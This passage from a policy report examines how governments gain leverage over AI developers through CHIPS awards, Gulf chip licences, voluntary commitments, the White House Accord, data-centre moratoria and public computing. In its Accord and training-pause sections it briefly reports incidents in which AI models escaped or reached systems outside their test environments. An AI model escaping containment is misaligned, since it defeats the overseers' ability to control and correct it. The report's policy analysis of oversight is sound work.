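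### What changed after the election

In March 2025 President Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act, and his administration set out to renegotiate the awards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said federal money should cover 4 percent or less of a project's value. Only two of the 40 projects had awards of 5 percent or less. Samsung, for example, had a $4.7 billion award for factories costing $37 billion, or nearly 13 percent. For the same award to equal 4 percent, Samsung would have had to invest about $118 billion.

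The demand had limited success. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) names two companies, TSMC and Micron, that got below 4 percent by promising to invest more, and Micron received another $275 million from the government. The administration was also threatening tariffs on imported chips, which gave both companies a separate reason to build in America. By July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or reduced.

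Companies without a final contract were in a weaker position. Twelve had signed only preliminary agreements by January 2025, and in June 2026 public records still showed no final award for any of them, though at least one, Bosch, appears in GAO's list of awards up to mid-July. The contract may not explain the whole difference, because the unsigned projects may have been weaker to begin with. Still, the comparison suggests that a signed lease under the Biden order on data centres would have been harder to undo than the order was.

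Between January 2025 and April 2026, the department and 14 companies also agreed to amend their signed contracts. The amendments changed workforce terms for nine of these companies and removed requirements to provide childcare for employees. One company got two more years to finish two projects, with new due dates and clawback dates, so that it could add a project elsewhere that would open sooner. In October 2026 the department let GlobalFoundries redirect up to $955 million of its award to different chip technologies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award*, and the company agreed to raise its investment at its New York and Vermont sites to $5 billion.

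Some of this flexibility is sensible, because a government that insisted on every original date could end up paying for a factory that nobody needed any more. But since the two sides can move the dates, "met every due date" does not necessarily mean that the original dates were met.

Intel got the largest concession. In August 2025 the department removed all of the company's unmet milestones in a deal that gave the government shares. Intel's six projects now count as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, the full amount of its award. The old terms tied the money to equipment and production, but Intel can meet the new one without finishing a factory. The government also agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion promptly, giving up its ability to withhold nearly three-quarters of the award. Intel said the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the money it had already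 received would end too.

By then, Intel's new factories in Ohio were years behind their original schedule. If the department had enforced the contract, it would have withheld money from a struggling company it considered vital to national security. A government could easily face the same problem with a large AI developer.

Signing an agreement with the government doesn't guarantee that the government will keep it. GAO found that the administration had cancelled other CHIPS awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided for research, including the one for a national semiconductor centre.

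Checking has been weaker than the milestone system suggests. In a separate review, GAO found that the department had no documented procedures for monitoring whether its fraud controls kept working, according to MeriTalk's *watchdog urges stronger fraud controls for chips program*. The department also hadn't considered audits to recover overpayments, which federal guidance requires even for far smaller programmes. Those gaps concern ordinary invoices, which are much easier to check than the security of a model's weights.

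### Chips for the Gulf

The American government has more leverage in the Gulf, because data centres there depend on its chip licences. During Trump's visit to the region in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said the UAE had promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It said the UAE had also promised to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones and to prevent anyone from passing chips on to buyers or countries that the licence doesn't cover.

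At $30–50 billion per gigawatt, including chips, matching the whole five-gigawatt campus would cost $150–250 billion. But a loan to a project that would have gone ahead anyway could satisfy the promise to "finance". Abu Dhabi's MGX had joined Stargate four months earlier, so some Emirati money was coming to American data centres without this agreement.

Washington reportedly held back the first large licences for several months, until the Emirates had made firm plans for the matching investment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third as many chips as were running at Abilene a month later. The department said both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. In May, Saudi Arabia had promised to invest $600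 billion in the United States, but that promise covered far more than AI and had no matching rule like the Emirati one.

Approving a limited number of chips at a time works much like paying by milestone. The United States can't easily recover a chip that has reached Riyadh, but it can refuse the next shipment, and Gulf operators will need new chips every few years. American law also allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction that breaks export rules, so officials can punish a violation without ending the relationship.

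Very little is publicly known about whether the Gulf companies have complied. The November announcement didn't include the licences, and American law normally keeps licence details confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether inspectors count the chips or check who rents the computing power remotely, or whether either company has broken a term. Checks on remote rental matter because a Chinese developer could use chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet without anyone moving them.

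On 15 November 2026, the Emirates and Qatar joined the United States and seven other countries in signing a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. Saudi Arabia did not sign. The Tribune's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* describes a shared framework for identifying what needs protection and five proposed working groups. The declaration may eventually lead to common security rules, but it provides no evidence about the chips already delivered.

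### Promises without a benefit to withdraw

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing their models for dangerous capabilities, protecting the weights of unreleased models, sharing information about risks and publishing reports on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. None received a permit, grant or anything else in exchange.

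*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places.

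Companies scored an average of 17 percent on protecting model weights, the commitment closest to what a government would want from a data-centre agreement. The three indicators covered cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company may protect its weights well but say little about it, partly because details could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly don't develop models. A 17 percent score therefore shows that the public couldn't check whether the companies had protected their weights, not that they had failed to do so. The White House had created no way to monitor the promises, though a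 government inspector could have examined the defences without publishing the details.

The first seven companies also limited their commitments to models more powerful overall than any then released, so a dangerous model that only matched existing ones wasn't covered. The study can't show how much the promises changed behaviour, because many of the companies would have tested their models and hired security staff anyway.

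In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made more specific promises to the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, describing the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. About a dozen companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, including some that had signed up after Seoul. Anyone can check whether a framework exists. The promise not to develop or deploy models that were too risky was more important but much harder to check, because each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had crossed them, and Wang and colleagues didn't score it.

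Anthropic had gone further on its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, included a pledge to pause developing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. On 24 February 2026, the company dropped this pledge in a new version of the policy, under which it would not pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it offered published plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

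Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, it could leave the frontier to less careful ones. That may be right, and the company had never claimed that competition was irrelevant. But competitors were always likely to be close behind when a pause would hurt the company most, so the original pledge was weakest in the situation it was written for. The new version is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic made in Seoul, which had no exception for a close race. No government could do anything about the change, because Anthropic had written the pledge and could rewrite it without outside approval.

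### The White House Accord

Seven months later, on 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the accord's wording to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached systems outside their test environments.

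The two-page accord has four steps. A company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. An independent committee of the company's board receives the findings and makes sure the problems are fixed.

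The accord's commitment to outside auditing is more concrete than most of the 2023 commitments, because a company either has an outside auditor or it doesn't. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements, so a company that skips a step faces no fine and loses no permit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also has no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

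Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, thinks this leaves too much to the companies because the accord doesn't define who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then give them a favourable review. It could also agree to leave the most serious risks out of its assessment, and customers might still take the report as approval of the whole system. These gaps are real, though Desai's firm sells AI audits and would profit from stricter rules about them.

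Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and announced dates for the next steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

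The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But an auditor hired at the end of December may have no finished standard to audit against until the end of January, when the board committee is supposed to meet. The first reviews will probably cover whether the teams and procedures exist, since there will have been little time to see whether they work. The companies also write the standards themselves.

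Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which run data centres for Anthropic and OpenAI, haven't signed the accord, although all three signed the electricity pledge in March. The accord doesn't give auditors the access they would need to inspect the physical security of those data centres.

### Why some terms lasted longer than others

| Commitment | What the government can withhold | How precise the duty is | Who checks | What happened |
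|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS construction milestones | The next payment | Specific works and dates | Commerce Department, with GAO auditing the programme | Companies met their due dates; Intel's remaining milestones were dropped |
| CHIPS limits on China | Later payments, and the award itself | A percentage of capacity | Commerce Department | No publicly cancelled or reduced award by July 2026 |
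| Gulf chip licences | The next shipment | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| 2023 White House commitments | Nothing | Mostly vague | Nobody | Average score of 53 percent on public evidence |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Nothing | Fairly specific | Mainly Anthropic | Withdrawn in 2026 |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Specific steps, without a common standard | Auditors the companies choose | First deadline on 31 December 2026 |

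Payment in stages has the best record, but nearly all the evidence comes from companies building factories they wanted. The childcare requirements are more like a safety duty, because they cost the companies money and had little to do with making chips. Staged payments didn't keep those requirements in place, because the officials who controlled the payments no longer wanted the childcare. Staged payments can enforce a condition only while the government still wants it met.

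Precise wording helped outsiders notice changes more than it constrained the companies. Anthropic's pledge was clear enough that people noticed when the company dropped it, whereas a vaguer promise could have stayed in the document without committing the company to anything. A company that breaks a precise promise also runs some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. But a company that openly withdraws a promise is not deceiving anyone about its future plans.

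The evidence on inspectors is the thinnest, because none of these cases includes an outsider with a legal right to enter a frontier developer's premises, examine its models and report to a government. Much is known about the CHIPS awards, including the terms the government gave up, because GAO had access to contracts and payment records. Nobody has published a comparable review of the Gulf licences. A safety agreement may need both an inspector for the company and an auditor for the officials who enforce it.

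The CHIPS awards offer only a little evidence that small penalties are more credible than large ones. The Commerce Department can withhold a payment until a company proves it has met the conditions, whereas a clawback means demanding money from a company that may be in trouble. The department hasn't publicly clawed back any money, which could mean either that the threat worked or that officials were reluctant to carry it out. Intel's case suggests reluctance, because the government gave up the clawback when the company was struggling.

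Whether a term survived elections depended partly on whether it was written into law. The China limits are in the act, and GAO mentions no change to them in its description of the amendments. The department had added the childcare and profit-sharing terms itself, so a new administration could bargain them away without asking Congress. Nobody revoked the 2023 commitments after the change of president, but this meant little because nobody was checking whether they were kept.

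All of this evidence comes from one change of administration and a law that members of both parties had voted for. A safety law passed by one party might not last as well. The cancelled research awards also give companies a reason to discount any benefit that arrives over several years.

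## Moratoria: withholding permission until safety laws pass

A moratorium forbids everyone to build AI infrastructure until a legislature has passed certain laws, so companies can't avoid safety terms by building on private land. Unlike conditional support, which offers companies a new benefit, a moratorium withholds a permission they used to get routinely.

In theory, companies would accept far stricter conditions to end a halt than to get a head start. In the Carnegie model, a six-month head start is worth less than 4 percent of a project's value, whereas a halt blocks the whole project. But no company can regain permission by behaving well, because only the legislature can end the halt. Companies would have to lobby for a law, and they would prefer a lenient one.

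### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The most ambitious proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 25 March as S. 4214. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

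The bill covers any site whose owner or operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can handle at least 20 kilowatts each. Modern AI chips usually need such equipment, so a company couldn't avoid the bill just by denying that it does AI work. But this second test would also cover a large scientific supercomputer, and its 20-megawatt threshold is low for frontier AI, at one-sixtieth of Abilene's planned capacity.

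The bill would bar companies from starting or continuing "construction or upgrading", so work would also stop at half-finished sites. It doesn't define upgrading, but it counts server racks and other equipment as part of a data centre, so replacing old chips with faster ones might be illegal. If so, the halt would affect every existing site within about four years, as its chips came due for replacement. Otherwise, owners could keep adding computing power inside their existing buildings.

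Congress would have to pass one or more laws before building could resume. These would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure they are safe and effective and don't threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centres couldn't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

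The list of conditions is long for a government that mainly wants safer models. A law creating a strong AI regulator wouldn't meet the conditions if it left out jobs or electricity bills. Read literally, the climate condition could also exclude most new gas plants.

One of the new laws would also have to say expressly that the moratorium is over. Without this requirement, a company could argue in court that a collection of weaker laws met the conditions. But it can't bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without passing any of the safeguards.

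Under the bill, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's finances, water, power, emissions, noise and jobs. It could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The required reports don't cover which models run at a site or how well the operator protects those models. The bill also sets no fine for building illegally.

Finally, the Commerce Department would have to ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws that cover everything on the American list, so under a strict reading the ban would cut off most allies as well as rivals. The export ban would continue after American construction resumed, because the clause that ends the construction halt doesn't apply to it.

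### What states did in 2026

New York was the first state to halt large data centers. Its legislature passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul imposed her own one-year pause by executive order on 14 July (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The pause gives officials time to write rules protecting residents and the environment, according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*. WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) describes her order as weaker than the legislature's bill, which she must act on by the end of the year.

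Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the affected projects at $10 billion. That is under 2 percent of what the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026, so they could easily shift that much building to other states.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott temporarily paused grid approvals for new data centres during his unsuccessful campaign against Gina Hinojosa, who wanted to stop all permits. Such a pause has little effect on a builder with its own power plant, as at Stargate's Shackelford County campus. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, halted state permits and called for a longer moratorium, according to *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, a Common Dreams opinion article by supporters of a national halt.

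New Mexico may be the next state to adopt a moratorium. Four Democratic legislators proposed one in July, which colleagues called "dead on arrival". By September the party's candidate for governor, Deb Haaland, had made a pause part of her platform. She won and has promised to order one on her first day in office. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that legislators are discussing an 18-month halt on new large sites and a bill that would make data centres cover their own energy costs. A few Democrats want a permanent ban.

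One of the original sponsors, Micaela Lara Cadena, worries that her new allies will weaken the rules that follow the pause. Those allies include Nathan Small, who chairs the House budget committee and was an early backer of Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI. Small says he changed his mind after hearing constituents' concerns about electricity prices and water. Lara Cadena's worry is reasonable, because a legislator can vote for a popular pause and then help write lenient rules to end it. As described so far, neither New York's halt nor New Mexico's plans would make permission to build depend on how companies test their AI models.

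### The November ballot measures

Many towns and counties had already imposed moratoria, though counts from March 2026 vary widely. Good Jobs First had found about 54, according to Common Dreams' *With First-of-Its-Kind Bill, Sanders and AOC Propose Moratorium*, while *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, claimed more than 100.

Ballot measures have a better record. Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 41 local measures on 3 November, and voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down the results.

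| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement in favour | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning, land use or negotiating terms that would help a project | 6 | Rejected |
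| Extra review of certain developments, in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

Harwood was the industry's only win. Some news reports gave different totals. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's count of 44 approved restrictions, which is more than the total number of measures Ballotpedia counted. Ballotpedia also recorded six votes earlier in the year, all in favour of limits. Clarksville, Arkansas, scheduled two more votes for 1 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on 15 December.

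Only three of the 41 measures were moratoria, all in Maine. The most common type was a full or partial ban, which gives companies no conditions to meet. A measure in Perry, Ohio, is closer to conditional support because it requires developers seeking certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. Nine of the 40 results against data centres were non-binding.

Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). That limit allows a small facility serving local businesses but excludes any site large enough for frontier training.

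### What voters object to

National polls show broad opposition to data centres. In an ABC News poll reported by American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), 72 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities and 66 percent opposed building more anywhere in the country. The small gap suggests that most opponents don't just want them built elsewhere. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 85 percent of Democrats, 76 percent of independents and 55 percent of Republicans opposed local data centres.

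The reasons people give are mostly local. Trapnell lists water, electricity demand, noise, land and pressure on utilities. In Ohio, where 55 percent of adults opposed construction in their communities, Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University found that concern about electric bills and the grid was equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming areas. In the June letter asking Congress for a national moratorium, more than 500 organisations also put energy, water and climate first. They added that these harms compound the effects AI is already having on jobs and society, according to Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers*.

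In the Quinnipiac poll, 79 percent of respondents said safety mattered more than innovation in AI. But someone can hold that view and oppose a nearby data centre only because of its noise. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, warns against treating the local votes as support for a ban on advanced AI, and says the backlash gives lawmakers leverage over siting, taxes and utilities.

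These motives affect what would end a moratorium. If higher bills are the main grievance, a law that makes data centres pay their full grid costs could satisfy enough voters for building to resume with no new rules on models. A bargain that ties construction to safety would then lose the public support that made it possible.

### The midterms and the next Congress

Democrats won a large majority in the House in November and took control of the Senate, where they will hold 56 of the 100 seats. Some winners had made data centres a main issue in their campaigns. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. But Democrats gained seats almost everywhere, and Durkin warned against reading the results too simply.

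On 17 November, current and incoming House Democrats gathered outside the Capitol to urge Congress to pass the moratorium bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) names two with useful positions: Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor, and Chellie Pingree, who is in line to lead the panel that funds the Interior Department. The party is still divided. Most House Democrats voted for the much milder Ratepayer Protection Act in September, and in October their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not yet organised a common position on a moratorium.

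The bill had not passed either chamber by early December. It lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even with every Democrat in favour, they would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. President Trump could then veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A federal halt is therefore very unlikely before his term ends in January 2029.

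Some Democrats are pursuing a narrower halt. Maxine Dexter of Oregon has introduced a bill to ban data centres on land managed by the Interior Department and the Forest Service, according to The National Memo's *Democrats in Congress Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*. As described, the bill wouldn't cover the Energy Department's sites, such as Portsmouth and Savannah River. Rashida Tlaib of Michigan wants a wider ban covering federally managed land, which could rule out the sites where the government can most easily demand safety terms.

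### Stopping training instead of construction

Sanders has a second bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that deals with models directly. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

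It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Landes reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations on a chip).

| | Construction moratorium | Training pause |
|---|---|---|
| What must stop | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Development of models above the computing threshold |
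| What can continue | Training and use of models on existing chips | Construction, and smaller training runs |
| When developers feel it | Mostly over later years, as new capacity fails to arrive | At once |
| What ends it | New laws, one of which expressly ends the halt | An agency with rules and a review process in place |
| Penalties | None specified, though officials could deny future permits | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of a company |

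A construction halt does little to stop training at first, because developers could keep using existing data centres to train models far larger than the threshold allows. Abilene, for example, had roughly 100,000 chips running in December 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they perform 10²⁰ a second and would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

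A construction halt would limit AI developers later, when they need data centres that haven't been built. Anthropic expected to need a 5-gigawatt data centre for a single training run in 2028. Developers could partly compensate by writing more efficient software or by moving chips from serving customers to training. The halt would also restrict hospitals and businesses that want to use existing models, even though it is supposed to address the dangers of new ones.

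During a training pause, companies could keep installing chips, then train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended. Regulators would then face a bigger jump in capability than if development had continued gradually. They would also find violations harder to detect than under a construction moratorium, because a construction site is visible from the road, while a training run looks much like other computing from outside the building.

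The training pause is closer to what people worried about AI safety want. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) links the bill to recent incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of AI companies have endorsed it, including an OpenAI safety researcher. The bill's sponsors called it a priority for a Democratic Congress, but Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* points out that by "superintelligence" he seemed to mean AI in general.

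### Would a construction halt produce a safety law?

A moratorium gives companies a financial reason to want a safety law, because delay is expensive. By Carnegie's estimate of what a one-year delay costs per gigawatt, a year-long halt to 10 gigawatts of projects, the size of Stargate's full commitment, would cost the builders about $54 billion. But companies also fear delay because their rivals might get ahead, and a national halt weakens that fear by making the rivals wait too.

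Companies that already own data centres would lose least from a moratorium. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports early market commentary that new local limits are making operating and fully approved sites more valuable, because they face less new competition and may earn higher rents. State law often protects approved projects, but a national halt that stopped them too would favour operating sites even more. Owners of those sites would still lose planned growth, but they could wait longer than a newcomer with no chips running. Some of the most influential companies would therefore have less reason to compromise.

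The companies also wouldn't need to support a strong law, since repealing the moratorium would let them build again without any safeguards. Some opponents of data centres may not want the halt to end. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that backs the bill, says it remains to be determined "if—not how" the industry can ever operate acceptably. A legislator who shares that view might vote against a good safety law because it would restart construction.

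Because Congress was far from passing any AI legislation, Axios' *Sanders and AOC unveil data center moratorium bill* warned that projects could be on hold for years. In the meantime, developers could release new models from existing sites under current rules. A shorter list of conditions for lifting the moratorium, perhaps only federal approval before release, would be easier to meet and would direct more of the moratorium's pressure toward safety.

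An open-ended halt also carries legal risk. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically require the government to compensate landowners, but suggested that courts should be more sceptical of a moratorium lasting over a year. Companies stopped halfway through construction by a law with no end date would have a stronger claim to compensation than those landowners did.

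Building could also move abroad. In the Carnegie model, before accounting for the war with Iran, a site in the Emirates was worth slightly more than an American one, so a halt at home would send companies there unless something stopped them. The bill tries to prevent this with an export ban, which no U.S. state can copy. The ban would work best against countries that depend on American chips. It would be least effective against China, which makes its own chips and is already restricted from buying the most advanced American ones.

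Supporters have replies to several of these objections. Sanders' office says the halt would "give democracy a chance to catch up" and stop a global race. It points out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said they would favour slowing down if others did too. A law binding every American company would partly meet that condition, though it couldn't bind China. The eventual approval process would also apply to products from existing data centres, which would remove some of their owners' advantage.

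Supporters can also argue that a deadlocked Congress currently benefits the builders, who can carry on without federal safety conditions. Under the bill, a deadlock would instead prevent new building, and the companies would have to persuade legislators to act. This argument is persuasive to people who think larger data centres make AI substantially more dangerous, but much less so to those who expect most of the danger to come from models that developers can already train.

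A fixed end date, like those in New York and the New Mexico proposal, would prevent an indefinite moratorium but weaken the pressure to pass a safety law. In the Carnegie model, an 18-month delay costs a 100-megawatt project about $877 million. If a company expected the safety law to cost it more than that, it would do better to oppose the law and wait for the moratorium to expire.

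## Public computing: building state-owned or state-funded capacity

Governments can speed up private data centre construction, attach conditions to it or halt it, but all three leave the data centres in private hands. Many governments also pay for computing capacity themselves, mostly for universities and small companies. This public compute ranges from supercomputers in national laboratories to vouchers for commercial clouds, and the government's control over it varies widely.

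### Who owns the chips and who can switch them off

In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) sorted the programmes of nine governments into four approaches. In a public option, the government pays for a machine and runs it, as Japan does with the ABCI system. In networked collaboration, it funds universities and non-profit institutes, which design and run the machines. In outsourced provision, it buys computing or models from private companies. Under state-corporate fusion, which is common in China and the United Arab Emirates, the government works through companies it owns, invests in or strongly influences.

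*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, groups programmes by how the computing reaches its users. A government can provide a large machine directly, built either for science in general or for AI in particular, support a network of smaller sites, or hand out vouchers for commercial clouds. Davies and Vipra consider publicly provided AI machines useful for safety research and national independence. Vouchers can help domestic start-ups, but the money may simply subsidise the big cloud companies.

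Neither classification deals directly with who could stop a machine in a dispute, which matters most for a government's leverage.

| Form | Examples | Who owns the chips | Who allocates time | Who can shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run machine | Japan's ABCI | A public body | The same body | The government |
| State-funded machine run by a contractor or university | US national laboratories; Isambard-AI in Bristol | The government or the university | The laboratory or a funding agency | The government, by ending the contract or the funding |
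| Purchased time | EU Gigafactories; India's AI Mission | Private companies | Public buyers for their share, the company for the rest | The company; the government can stop buying |
| Vouchers and donated credits | The US research pilot | Cloud companies | A public agency picks the recipients | The company |
| State company | G42 in Abu Dhabi; city-owned data centres in China | The company | The company, under official influence | The state, where it has control as owner |

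A state can keep control of a computer without running it day to day. The US Energy Department owns most of America's national laboratories and hires contractors to operate them, so it can replace a contractor and keep the computers. India can't do this with the more than 18,000 chips that its AI Mission had sourced from ten companies by early 2025, because the companies own them. The companies promised discounted rates for an initial 36 months. If they don't renew the discount, India will keep the models and skills its researchers developed, but it will have no machines.

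Outsourcing is the fastest approach, but Sitaraman and Parek argue that it leaves officials less able to understand, buy and regulate AI. That is plausible, but their study and the Ada Lovelace study mostly describe how programmes are designed. Neither measures whether governments that ran their own machines later regulated AI better.

### The main programmes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Companies donate most of what it offers, including cloud computing from Amazon and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In September 2026 the foundation chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead a permanent operations centre, but Congress still hasn't given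 the programme permanent legal status. In 2023 a federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years, far more than the pilot has received.

NSF's newer programme of regional hubs is worth $100 million and will support up to ten groups of states, universities and companies. NSF will pay for coordination, training and teaching materials, but the regional partners have to supply the machines.

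The Genesis Mission has access to much more computing. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, using the Energy Department's supercomputers and data. A month earlier, the department had announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. It would be the closest public counterpart to a private frontier site. But the department plans to build it with Nvidia and Oracle under a model that lets companies invest in the machine and use it, so public researchers will have to share its chips.

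California has planned but not yet built CalCompute, a public cloud for research into safe and equitable AI. A 2025 state law, SB 53, set up a consortium to design it. The consortium's report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027, and the law itself provided no money to buy chips.

The European Union builds public computing capacity through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools EU and national money for supercomputers. It has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 AI Factories, which offer free support to start-ups and small companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has the computing power of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The planned AI Gigafactories are meant to be at least three to four times as large.

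Britain's AI Research Resource began with a £500 million plan for supercomputers at Bristol and Cambridge. Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The designers of Dawn, the Cambridge machine, chose Intel chips partly to avoid depending on Nvidia's software. Researchers have used the machines for work on climate, nuclear energy and medicine. After the 2024 election, the new government withdrew £1.3 billion of planned computing projects, which shows that public capacity funded through annual budgets can be cancelled before it is in use. The following year, the government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It also wants to enlarge the research resource twentyfold by 2030.

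In 2024, India's government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its AI Mission. By late 2025, the mission's computing pool had grown to about 38,000 chips, which start-ups and researchers rent at below-market rates. The mission also funds models for Indian languages that private developers are unlikely to serve well.

China's state-backed computing is harder to measure, because cities, provinces, state companies and private firms often share projects. The national Eastern Data, Western Computing plan steers data centres to the thinly populated west. City governments own many of the sites, and public funds invest in AI start-ups. Building ahead of demand has been wasteful in places. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing two Chinese news outlets, that up to 80 percent of the newly built capacity was idle. Some of it was in the wrong place or had the wrong chips for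 the work customers wanted.

### Seven Gigafactories and one Texan campus

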